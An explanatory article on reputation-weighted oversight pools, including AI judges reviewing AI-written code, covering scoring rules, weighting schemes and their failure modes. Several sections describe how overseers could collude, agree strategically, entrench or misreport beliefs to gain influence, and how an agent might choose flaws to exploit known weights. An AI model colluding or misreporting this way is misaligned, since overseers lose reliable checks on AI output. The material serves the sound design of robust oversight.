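# Reputation-weighted decision power in oversight systems, and how it is manipulated

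## What is reputation-weighted decision power?

Reputation-weighted decision power is a way for a group to make decisions. Several judges assess the same item, and judges whose earlier judgements were more accurate have more say in the outcome. Each judge's record changes with every decision, so its influence shifts over time.

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses the American election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight as its motivating example. The site weighted each polling firm's polls based partly on the firm's past performance, then used the weighted average to make its forecast. Similar weights are used in rating fact-checking notes on the social network X, in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and in panels of AI models that grade the output of other AI models.

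An AI agent can produce work much faster than one person can check it, so an organisation may want several checkers, some of them AI models. It then needs a rule for settling their disagreements, and an obvious candidate is to give more say to the checkers who have been right before.

### The loop

Take ten overseers who approve or reject code that an AI agent has written. An overseer is a person or an AI model that judges an item, here a single change to a program, and the ten together form the pool. Each change goes through the same steps:

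1. Each overseer reports "approve" or "reject".
2. The pool combines the ten reports, counting each one according to its overseer's weight, and accepts or refuses the change.
3. Each overseer receives a score for its report.
4. The score raises or lowers the overseer's reputation, which is a running measure of how good its judgements have been. The ten reputations then set the weights for the next change.

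The usual way to combine the reports is a reputation-weighted average. Let $x_i$ be the report of overseer $i$, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject", and let $R_i$ be its reputation. The weight $w_i$ is the overseer's share of all the reputation in the pool, and the pool's verdict $S$ is the weighted sum of the reports:

$$w_i = \frac{R_i}{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_{10}}, \qquad S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10}$$

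The pool accepts the change when $S$ is above one half. If all ten reputations are equal, every weight is one tenth and the formula is an ordinary majority vote. If one overseer has twice the reputation of each of the other nine, it holds 2/11 of the weight, about 18%, while each of the others holds about 9%.

The reports can also be numerical scores. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same average to the scores from 1 to 10 that a pool of language models give one another's answers. Another way to combine scores is a weighted median, which is an option in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework in which a panel of AI models rates medical answers for possible harm. The program sorts the panel's scores from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order and returns the score at which the running total passes half of the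 total weight. By default, it ignores the weights and takes the plain median. For approve-or-reject reports, the weighted average and the weighted median lead to the same decision, except in ties.

Step 4 needs a rule for updating reputations. A common one, in the standard version that Roughgarden and Schrijvers set out, multiplies an overseer's reputation by $1 - \eta\ell$ after each item. Here $\ell$ is the overseer's loss, which for a yes-or-no report is 0 if the report was right and 1 if it was wrong. The learning rate $\eta$, a number between 0 and one half, sets how much reputation a mistake removes. With a rate of 0.2, each mistake removes a fifth of the overseer's reputation. A correct report leaves its reputation unchanged, and its weight grows only because others have lost reputation.

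### Judges and the judged

Reputation in this sense belongs to the overseer doing the judging, and it gives that overseer a say in how others are rated. The more familiar kind belongs to whoever is being judged. For example, a seller's stars on an online marketplace help buyers decide whether to trust that seller, but they give the seller no say in how the marketplace rates anyone else. A false reputation does wider damage when it belongs to an overseer, because it skews the decision on every item the pool judges, while a seller with fake stars cheats only its own customers.

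Some systems score a participant's contributions and judgements separately. Community Notes, the note-rating programme on X, gives contributors a "writing impact" that rises when others find their notes helpful and a separate "rating impact" for their verdicts on other people's notes (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Hahn and colleagues use a single score for both roles. In their pool, two models answer the same instruction, the remaining models mark both answers, and the model with the better marks gains reputation. That reputation then determines how much the model's own marks count when it judges.

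The merged design is based on the assumption that a model that answers well also judges well. Hahn and colleagues report that weighting the judges by reputation improved their results. This gives the assumption some support, although the reputations are calculated without any independent check.

### Where the scores come from

In step 3 of the loop, the designer has to decide what an overseer's report must match to earn a good score, and much else depends on that choice.

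One possibility is an audit, an independent check that establishes the right answer for an item but takes extra work. For example, a senior engineer might spend a day tracing what a code change actually does. Sometimes events reveal the answer without an audit, as when an election shows whether pollsters were right or a crash exposes a software fault. The other possibility is consensus scoring, which needs no outside information because it rates an overseer by whether it agreed with the pool's final decision.

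Suppose the agent submits a change that works but leaves users' passwords readable in a log file. Seven overseers miss the flaw and approve the change, while three notice it and reject the change. All ten start with a reputation of 1, so the change passes with 70% of the weight. If an audit then finds the flaw, the seven each lose a fifth of their reputation. Under consensus scoring, the pool's decision counts as correct, so the three who rejected the change each lose a fifth instead. The table shows the combined weight of the seven if the same split recurs on later changes with this kind of flaw.

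| Flawed change | Weight of the seven, with audits | Weight of the seven, with consensus scoring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 65% | 74% |
| Third | 60% | 78% |
| Fourth | 54% | 82% |
| Fifth | 49% | 85% |

Both columns use the same reports. After four audits, the three careful overseers outweigh the other seven, and the pool rejects the fifth change. With consensus scoring, the pool accepts all five changes, by a widening margin.

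The example was chosen to show consensus scoring performing badly. Whenever the pool's decision is correct, the two methods give every overseer the same score. In a pool that is nearly always right, the members who often dissent will mostly be the weak ones, so consensus scoring sorts the overseers reasonably well without extra work. It fails on items where the majority shares a mistake, because it takes weight away from the overseers who could have corrected it.

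Both kinds of scoring exist in practice, sometimes in a weaker form. The optional weights in *No-Harm-Jury* come from each model's past agreement with human judgements, so human opinion stands in for the audited answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system that uses consensus scoring to help sort shop products into the categories used in price statistics. Assessors vote on whether a label is valid. The system adds up their votes by weight, then slightly raises or lowers each assessor's weight depending on whether their vote agreed with the total. An AI model takes part under the same rule as the people.

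Weights in that system are capped, and an assessor who agrees with the consensus more often than not gradually rises to the cap and tends to stay there. If most assessors do so, their weights end up nearly equal, and the system is again close to one vote each. X also uses a form of consensus scoring. Its documentation page *contributor scores* defines a rater's helpfulness score by how well the rater's verdicts match the notes' eventual status.

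### Why the oversight of AI leans towards consensus

Audits would be the natural choice if they took little time, but in AI oversight they seldom do. This problem is called scalable oversight, a term that goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. The real test of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Developers therefore rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under the rug. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested combining a few uses of the slow test with many uses of a quick one. For the pool of ten, that might mean auditing one change in fifty and scoring the rest by consensus.

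*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that human oversight will remain too expensive to apply to everything a powerful model does. It describes an increasingly common solution, which is to use cheaper AI judges, but acknowledges that they will be less accurate than human oversight and typically weaker than the systems they monitor.

In software, checking can quickly become the scarce resource. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging as of May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic tested that reviewer on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat site. Anthropic could run that test only because the incidents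 had already exposed the bugs, serving as a late and damaging kind of audit.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures call for some caution. However, an independent study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), also finds that human bottlenecks later in the software delivery process limit the gains from AI coding tools, because extra AI output is a poor substitute for the missing human effort.

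In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted the comments that human reviewers left on code in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The fall suggests that people are reading less closely, though fewer comments need not mean worse review. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

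The other half of the problem is difficulty, because spending more on an audit does not help if no available auditor knows the answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy". Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, are ones where experts can verify success and reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks have unclear criteria, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of them. The paper's main example of a task where this happens is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system. The ten overseers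 have a comparatively easy job, because an audit takes a lot of resources but is usually possible. A pool that judged safety research would often have nothing to check its judgements against.

Expert agreement is a weak replacement in such cases. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to abandon it. If physicists in 1880 had been scored on how well they agreed with the consensus, those who doubted the aether would have lost influence.

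The lack of right answers also limits what research can establish. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can mark and ordinary participants cannot. The participants work with an AI system that they have no reason to trust, and the experts take no part until they judge the result at the end. The evidence then has to carry over to situations where no such expert check is available. Practice is even further behind, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses scalable oversight protocols in production.

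Consensus scoring avoids all of these obstacles because every item gets a decision, which produces a score immediately and at no extra cost. Designers who cannot afford or obtain audits will be drawn to it.

### Collusion, strategic agreement and entrenchment

When a pool gives more decision power to overseers with good records, overseers have a reason to want a good record even if they don't deserve one. Consensus scoring makes a good record easier to get, because an overseer can earn it by agreeing with the other overseers rather than by judging correctly.

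Overseers collude when they coordinate their reports to change a decision or to raise one another's reputations. In the pool of ten, with equal weights, four overseers who always vote together need only two of the other six to carry any decision.

Strategic agreement is when an overseer, acting alone, goes against its own judgement and reports what it expects the majority to say, to protect its reputation. For example, an overseer that spots the readable passwords but expects seven colleagues to approve stands to lose a fifth of its reputation by speaking up.

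Entrenchment occurs when an overseer keeps a high weight that its judgement no longer deserves. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the AI agent may switch to a programming language that the pool's most trusted reviewer never learned, while the reviewer keeps all the weight it earned on the old one.

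## When does weighting by past accuracy beat one vote each?

One vote each is a strong method when overseers err independently, meaning that one overseer's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance that the others get it wrong. A majority of three independent overseers, each right 70% of the time, is right 78% of the time. With nine overseers this rises to 90%, and with twenty-five to 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. If the overseers are all equally accurate, no weights can improve on the majority, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves for pools of language models. Weights can help only when accuracies differ and the pool can measure the differences well enough.

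### The best weights for independent overseers

Suppose that the pool knows each overseer's accuracy $p$, and that sound and flawed code changes are equally common. An overseer with an accuracy of 0.9 approves 90% of sound changes and 10% of flawed ones, so its approval makes the odds that a change is sound nine times higher. In general, an approval multiplies those odds by $p/(1-p)$, and a rejection divides them by the same number. If the overseers err independently, the pool can simply multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each overseer a weight:

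$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The pool accepts a change when the overseers who approve it have more total weight than those who reject it. This rule always picks the more probable answer, so no other rule is right more often. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman present the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), then ask what happens when votes depend on one another.

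| Accuracy | Log-odds weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

An overseer who is right 90% of the time counts more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. An overseer who is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so their approval counts towards rejection. If sound changes are more common than flawed ones, the weights stay the same and the pool adds a constant in favour of approval. For example, if 90% of changes are sound, the constant is 2.20, as if one more overseer with 90% accuracy always voted to approve.

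Shapley and Grofman's main example has five overseers, two with an accuracy of 0.9 and three with an accuracy of 0.6. Under log-odds weights, the two strong overseers decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the three weak ones decides when the strong two disagree. Both strong overseers are right 81% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and the weak majority is right in 64.8% of those cases. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648, or 92.7%.

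| Rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 87.7% |
| The best overseer decides alone | 90.0% |
| Weights proportional to accuracy, with a coin toss for ties | 90.2% |
| Log-odds weights | 92.7% |

In a group of two overseers with accuracy 0.9 and three with accuracy 0.6, one vote each does worse than a single strong overseer because the three weak members can outvote the two strong ones. Weighting each vote by accuracy barely helps, since the two strong members then only tie with the three weak ones, with a total weight of 1.8 on each side. A designer who uses past accuracy directly as the weight therefore loses much of the possible gain.

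The exact weights matter less than which groups can outvote which others. Weights of 1/3 for each strong overseer and 1/9 for each weak one lead to the same decisions as the log-odds weights in this example. However, a small change in accuracy can change the best rule. With three overseers whose accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, Shapley and Grofman show that the most accurate one should decide alone. If the weakest improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the best rule becomes one vote each.

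### Short records

In practice, the pool has to estimate each overseer's accuracy from audited items. For an overseer with accuracy $p$, the typical error after $m$ audits is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. If the accuracy is 90%, that is 9.5 percentage points after ten audits and 3 after 100.

Reliably telling an overseer with 90% accuracy from one with 80% takes about 100 audited items. After ten items, the weaker overseer has the better record about one time in six, and the two are tied about one time in five. After 100 items, the weaker one is ahead only about 2% of the time. A pool that audits one change in fifty has to process 5,000 changes to audit 100 of them.

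Log-odds weights are especially sensitive to luck near the top of the scale. An overseer with ten right answers out of ten has a measured accuracy of 100%, which gives it an infinite weight and control of every decision. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe a Bayesian correction, which combines the record with a prior expectation. The designer expresses that expectation as two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like imaginary right and wrong answers added to every record. An overseer with $k$ right answers out of $m$ then has this weight:

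$$w = \log\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance. An overseer who has been right ten times out of ten then gets a weight of 2.40, and one with no record gets a weight of zero.

The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can still decide whether weighting helps. Suppose three independent overseers are each 80% accurate but happen to get 10, 8 and 7 of their first ten audited items right. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, their weights are 2.40, 1.10 and 0.69. The first overseer outweighs the other two combined, so the pool is right 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% under one vote each. If the designer expects accuracies near 80% and chooses $\alpha=80$ and $\beta=20$, the weights are 1.50, 1.39 and 1.33, and the pool decides by ordinary majority.

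Berend and Kontorovich simulated pools of five overseers to see how long the records need to be. They compared uncorrected log-odds weights with a more cautious rule, which weights each overseer by measured accuracy minus one half. The log-odds weights overtook the cautious rule after about 13 audited items per overseer when the true accuracies were chosen to put the cautious rule at the greatest disadvantage, and after about 60 when they were drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The Bayesian weights beat both rules throughout the random test, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matched the distribution of accuracies.

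Economic forecasters call the same difficulty the "forecast combination puzzle". Plain averages of several forecasts have repeatedly beaten weighted averages that should be better in theory. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, concludes that simple combinations are hard to beat. In M4, a large forecasting competition, one equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

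Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports earlier findings that an estimated weight can be further from the best weight than an equal weight is, and that estimating the weight often loses more accuracy than a perfect weight could gain. For two forecasts, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the variance added by estimation as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Longer records reduce this error only if the forecasters' relative accuracy stays stable, which it often doesn't. These results concern numerical forecasts, but a pool that votes on code faces the same trade-off.

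Weighting helps more when the overseers differ widely in accuracy. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares equal and accuracy-weighted votes among language-model answers in 60 test settings. Weighting added 4.4 percentage points on average in the seven settings where accuracies varied most, and 1.1 points in the other 53. Both estimates are biased upward, because the weights were calculated from the same questions used to measure the gains.

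*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) avoids that problem by estimating each judge's accuracy on half of the labelled items and testing the pool on the other half. The judges were AI models that chose the better of two answers. JudgeBench and RewardBench are sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Rule | JudgeBench, 38 judges | RewardBench, 104 judges |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 70.4% | 90.2% |
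| Weights proportional to accuracy | 70.7% | 91.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Log-odds weights, three most accurate judges only | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Log-odds weights gained about 3.5 points on both tests, while weights proportional to accuracy gained less than one. Keeping only three judges helped even more. If the judges had erred independently and Li had known their accuracies exactly, dropping judges could not have beaten log-odds weighting, because adding a correctly weighted vote never makes the best rule worse. Li had about 1,500 labelled items for estimating accuracy on RewardBench, so too little data is unlikely to be the whole explanation there, and shared errors are probably part of it.

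The weaker judges still helped estimate how sure the pool should be. After Li used the labelled items to correct each pool's stated probabilities, the full pool's probabilities were better than those of the three or five most accurate judges on all four sets tested. An oversight system could use such probabilities to decide which items most need an audit.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Log-odds weights need independent errors and good estimates of accuracy. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, needs neither. It is the audited version of the loop in the previous section. Each overseer starts with a weight of 1 and loses a fixed fraction $\eta$ of its weight after each mistake.

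Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, prove that the number of wrong decisions has an upper limit:

$$M \le 2(1+\eta)\,m + \frac{2\ln n}{\eta}$$

$M$ is the number of items the pool gets wrong, $n$ is the number of overseers, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inequality holds for any overseer, where $m$ is the number of mistakes that overseer made, so it is most useful for the one who made the fewest.

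If ten overseers judge 1,000 changes with a learning rate of 0.2, and the best of them makes 50 mistakes, the pool makes at most 2.4 × 50 + 23, or 143, wrong decisions. The 23 is there because the pool doesn't know at the start which overseer is best, and it stays the same however many changes the pool judges. A higher learning rate reduces the 23 but increases the 2.4.

The proof tracks the total weight in the pool, which starts at $n$:

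1. Whenever the pool is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and that weight shrinks by the fraction $\eta$. The total therefore falls to at most $1-\eta/2$ of what it was.
2. After $M$ wrong decisions, the total is at most $n(1-\eta/2)^M$.
3. An overseer who has made $m$ mistakes still has a weight of $(1-\eta)^m$, and this cannot be more than the total.
4. So $(1-\eta)^m \le n(1-\eta/2)^M$. Taking logarithms and simplifying gives the limit on $M$.

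The proof doesn't use probability, so the limit holds whether or not the overseers' errors are independent. Arora and colleagues note that the events may even depend on the current weights. The limit would therefore hold against an AI agent that knew the weights and chose its flaws to exploit them, as long as audits revealed the right answers.

Giving each overseer one vote has no comparable guarantee, because the same majority can be wrong every time. In the earlier password example, it would have accepted every flawed change, while the audited pool accepted only four. Because the three careful overseers made no mistakes, the guarantee capped the pool's wrong decisions at 23.

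The guarantee still allows the pool roughly twice as many mistakes as its best overseer, and Arora and colleagues note that no rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller multiple. A pool can remove the factor of two by choosing its answer at random, giving each side a probability equal to its share of the weight. In the example with 1,000 changes, this lowers the limit on the expected number of wrong decisions from 143 to about 72. However, the pool would sometimes approve a change that overseers with 90% of the weight had rejected, which would be hard to defend in safety work.

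The limit also covers only items with a known right answer. If a pool audits one change in fifty, the limit applies only to mistakes on those audited changes, with no guarantee that the rest are similar. Under consensus scoring, $M$ is always zero however many flawed changes get through, so the limit is worthless. The limit also weakens when overseers misreport their beliefs to gain influence, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers show.

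In the long run, the algorithm also concentrates weight far more than the log-odds rule does. In the earlier example of five overseers, a typical strong overseer (accuracy 0.9) has made 10 mistakes after 100 audited items, and a typical weak one (accuracy 0.6) has made 40. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weak one has about a thousandth of the strong one's weight, while under log-odds weights it would have nearly a fifth. When the two strong overseers disagree, the weak ones can then decide the result only if the strong ones have almost identical records. The pool usually follows whichever strong overseer has the better record, so it is right about 90% of the time, compared with 92.7% under log-odds weights. The algorithm keeps a pool from doing much worse than its best member, but it can ignore useful information from the others.

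### Shared errors

Suppose a pool has six overseers. Four are copies of one AI model with an accuracy of 0.7, and they always give the same answer. The other two each have an accuracy of 0.8 and err independently of each other and of the copies.

Suppose four of six overseers are copies that always vote the same way and are right 70% of the time, while the other two are independent and each right 80% of the time. If votes are weighted as though all six were independent, each copy gets a log-odds weight of 0.85 and each of the others gets 1.39. The copies then always outvote the other two, by 3.39 to 2.77, and the pool is right 70% of the time. One vote each gives the same result, and either independent overseer would do better alone. If the copies are counted as a single vote, any two of the three votes form a majority, and the pool is right 86.4% of the time.

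Detecting the problem requires comparing the four copies' records to see that they make their mistakes on the same items. Longer individual records would not reveal it, because each copy is right 70% of the time. The weighted majority algorithm reduces the copies' power even without that comparison. With a learning rate of 0.2, the two independent overseers can outvote the copies once each copy has made four more audited mistakes than either of them, which takes about 40 audited items on average.

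Real overseers rarely share all their errors. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a partly overlapping pool is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of overseers and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Four identical copies are worth one vote. With an average correlation of 0.4, ten overseers are worth 2.2 votes, and adding more with the same correlation can't raise the total above 2.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found about that much overlap in the errors of nine language models, and weighting the models by accuracy hardly helped.

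Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping overseers who tend to err together into blocs. Each bloc decides by the rule that works best for its members, then casts a single vote, weighted by the log-odds of its measured accuracy. They expect this to work well as long as correlations between blocs are small.

Correlation can also help a pool, if overseers tend to err on different items. Shapley and Grofman imagine three overseers, exactly one of whom is sure to be wrong about each item, though nobody knows which one. If each of the other two is right 90% of the time, each overseer is right only 60% of the time overall. Yet the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent overseers of the same accuracy. A unanimous vote in this pool is always wrong, so the best rule is to follow a split majority and reverse a unanimous one, but no set of weights can do both.

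## Does an overseer who wants influence report what it believes?

Log-odds weighting and the weighted majority algorithm both use overseers' reports as if they were honest. But an overseer that wants a high weight may gain more of it by misreporting, even if an audit eventually reveals the right answer for every item. Whether misreporting helps depends on the rule the pool uses to lower weights for errors.

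Roughgarden and Schrijvers model this problem with overseers who report probabilities instead of casting votes. Each overseer forms a private belief, for example that a code change has a 70% chance of being sound, but can report any probability. The pool decides by the weighted average, as before, and updates the weights once the truth is known. Each overseer wants only to maximize its weight after the update, and it calculates its expected weight from its own belief. The concern is also practical, because FiveThirtyEight publishes ratings of pollsters, and a pollster with a low rating can lose business.

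### Absolute and squared error

The simplest measure of error is the absolute error, the distance between the report and the truth. A report of 0.7 has an error of 0.3 if the change is sound and 0.7 if it is flawed. The usual update rule uses this error as the loss $\ell$.

Suppose an overseer believes that a change has a 49% chance of being sound. If it reports $p$, its expected error is:

$$0.49(1-p) + 0.51p = 0.49 + 0.02p$$

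The expected error is smallest when $p$ is 0. An honest report of 0.49 has an expected error of 0.4998, and a report of 0 has an expected error of 0.49. The gain is tiny, but the overseer gets all of it only by reporting 0. Similarly, an overseer whose belief is above one half does best by reporting 1.

If a second overseer with the same weight is certain that the change is sound, the average belief is 74.5%, and pooling the two beliefs would approve the change. But under absolute error the overseers report 0 and 1, which produces a tie. These reports don't show that the first overseer was unsure and the second was certain.

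Squaring the error removes the incentive. An overseer with belief $b$ who reports $p$ then has this expected loss:

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The overseer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=b$. The overseer with a belief of 49% now has an expected loss of 0.2499 if it reports 49%, and 0.49 if it reports 0.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, including the squared-error rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950, often called the Brier score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that the overseers in their model have a reason to be honest if and only if the pool updates weights by a proper scoring rule. Learning algorithms that give this incentive are called incentive-compatible, or truthful. The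 rule must also be bounded, because weights must stay positive. This excludes the logarithmic score, which is also proper, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

### What honesty costs the pool

Updating weights by squared error would solve the problem if the designer also judged the pool by squared error. But a pool that approves or rejects code is either right or wrong, and counting its wrong decisions amounts to adding up absolute errors. The pool then has to update weights by squared error while the designer judges it by absolute error.

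Suppose one overseer always reports 0.5, and another reports 0 or 1 and is right on every second item. Over two items, both have a total absolute error of 1, but their total squared errors are 0.5 and 1, so weighting by squared error gives the first overseer more influence. If that overseer later starts making confident mistakes, it keeps its extra influence on the pooled judgment for a while, even though the other now has the lower absolute error, which is the measure that matters. Every strictly proper scoring rule favours the overseer who reports 0.5 to some degree, because the rule must give someone who believes 0.5 a reason to report it.

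The usual measure of a learning algorithm's success is its regret, which is the pool's total loss minus the total loss of the best single overseer in hindsight. When overseers may misreport, the best overseer's loss is calculated from its beliefs rather than its reports. An algorithm has vanishing regret if its regret per item falls towards zero as the number of items grows.

The table shows the pool's worst-case long-run loss as a multiple of the best overseer's loss. All losses are absolute errors, and "selfish" overseers care only about their weight.

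| Overseers and weight update | Pool follows the heavier side | Pool chooses at random, in proportion to weight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, absolute error | 2 | 1 |
| Selfish, absolute error | 4 | 2 |
| Selfish, proper scoring rule | at most 3.41 | at most 2.62 |

The 4 comes from an example in which two overseers report 0 and 1 on each of 1,000 items and the pool is wrong every time. Because exactly one of them is wrong on each item, one overseer is wrong on at most 500. If that overseer's belief was just on the wrong side of one half whenever it was wrong, and certain whenever it was right, its beliefs would have a loss of about 250. The pool's loss is 1,000, about 4 times as large.

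Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove the guarantee of 3.41, or $2+\sqrt{2}$, for a truthful algorithm based on the spherical score, another proper rule. For pools that choose at random, they prove a limit of 2.62 with the Brier score, using a slight modification that stops the pool from randomising when the weighted average is close to 0 or 1. This worst-case limit is no better than the one for absolute error. Rounding a belief to 0 or 1 at most doubles an overseer's loss, so a random pool that accepts the rounded reports can lose at most about twice as much as its best overseer.

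Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that no natural algorithm, truthful or not, can achieve vanishing regret here. Natural algorithms multiply each overseer's weight by a factor that depends on that overseer's report and the outcome, and they meet mild conditions on how reports vary with beliefs. With honest overseers, a pool that chooses at random achieves vanishing regret, so selfishness makes the problem strictly harder.

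These are worst cases, in which the outcomes are chosen to hurt the pool. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated ten overseers who moved between well-informed and badly informed spells. After 200,000 items, pools using proper scoring rules had a loss about 0.3% above the best overseer's, compared with 14% for the pool using absolute error. The choice of proper rule made little difference. Getting honest reports therefore appears to matter much more in ordinary conditions than one would expect from the theorems.

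### Influence as a share

An overseer's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so doubling every weight gives nobody more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that scoring by squared error therefore doesn't guarantee honest reports when overseers care about their share.

Suppose ten overseers have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.2. Nine report that a change is certainly flawed, while the tenth believes it has a 50% chance of being sound. If the change is sound, the other nine each lose a fifth of their weight, so any weight the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore gains more influence from being accurate when the change is sound than when it is flawed, and it does best by reporting a chance of about 54% rather than 50%.

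The exaggeration depends on the learning rate. With a rate of one half, the best report in this example is about 0.62, and with a rate of 0.02 it is 0.504. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that standard online learning algorithms are approximately truthful, and concludes that popular algorithms are already essentially robust to this kind of manipulation.

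Freeman and colleagues found a way to make honesty exactly optimal. Their algorithm compares each overseer's loss $\ell_i$ with the pool's average loss $\bar\ell$, weighted by share, and updates the share $w_i$ directly:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\right)$$

Overseers who do better than average gain what the others lose, so the shares always add up to one without being divided by a changing total. An overseer's new share falls linearly as its loss rises, with the same slope whatever the outcome. It therefore maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting what it believes. The design comes from betting schemes in which each participant stakes money on a forecast and the most accurate ones take money from the rest.

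The algorithm's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $T$ items and $K$ overseers. With ten overseers, this limit is 96 after 1,000 items and 960 after 100,000, so the limit per item falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because the designer here also judges the pool by a proper scoring rule.

Freeman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people forecast all 267 games of an American football season. Given the same forecasts, it did almost exactly as well as the ordinary multiplicative rule, so making truthful reporting the best strategy reduced accuracy little compared with that rule. Another standard algorithm, called Hedge, did better than both. The forecasts had already been made, so the tests couldn't measure whether the algorithm makes people more honest.

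### Contests with a single winner

Many forecasting contests reward only those at the top of the ranking, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, and the one with the better score on a proper scoring rule wins the prize. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

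Contestants do behave this way. The data science platform Kaggle runs a yearly contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Contestants who are behind benefit from exaggerating, because it makes their scores more variable. A clear leader has the opposite incentive, to hedge. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and everyone else knows nothing and reports 50%. If the true probabilities are all 90% or 10% and there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting 70% and 30% than by staying close to the truth. Her average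 score falls, but so does the risk that someone else wins. Adding events doesn't solve the problem, although people who run such contests commonly believe it does. However, Monroe and colleagues prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure about the other's reports and the outcomes.

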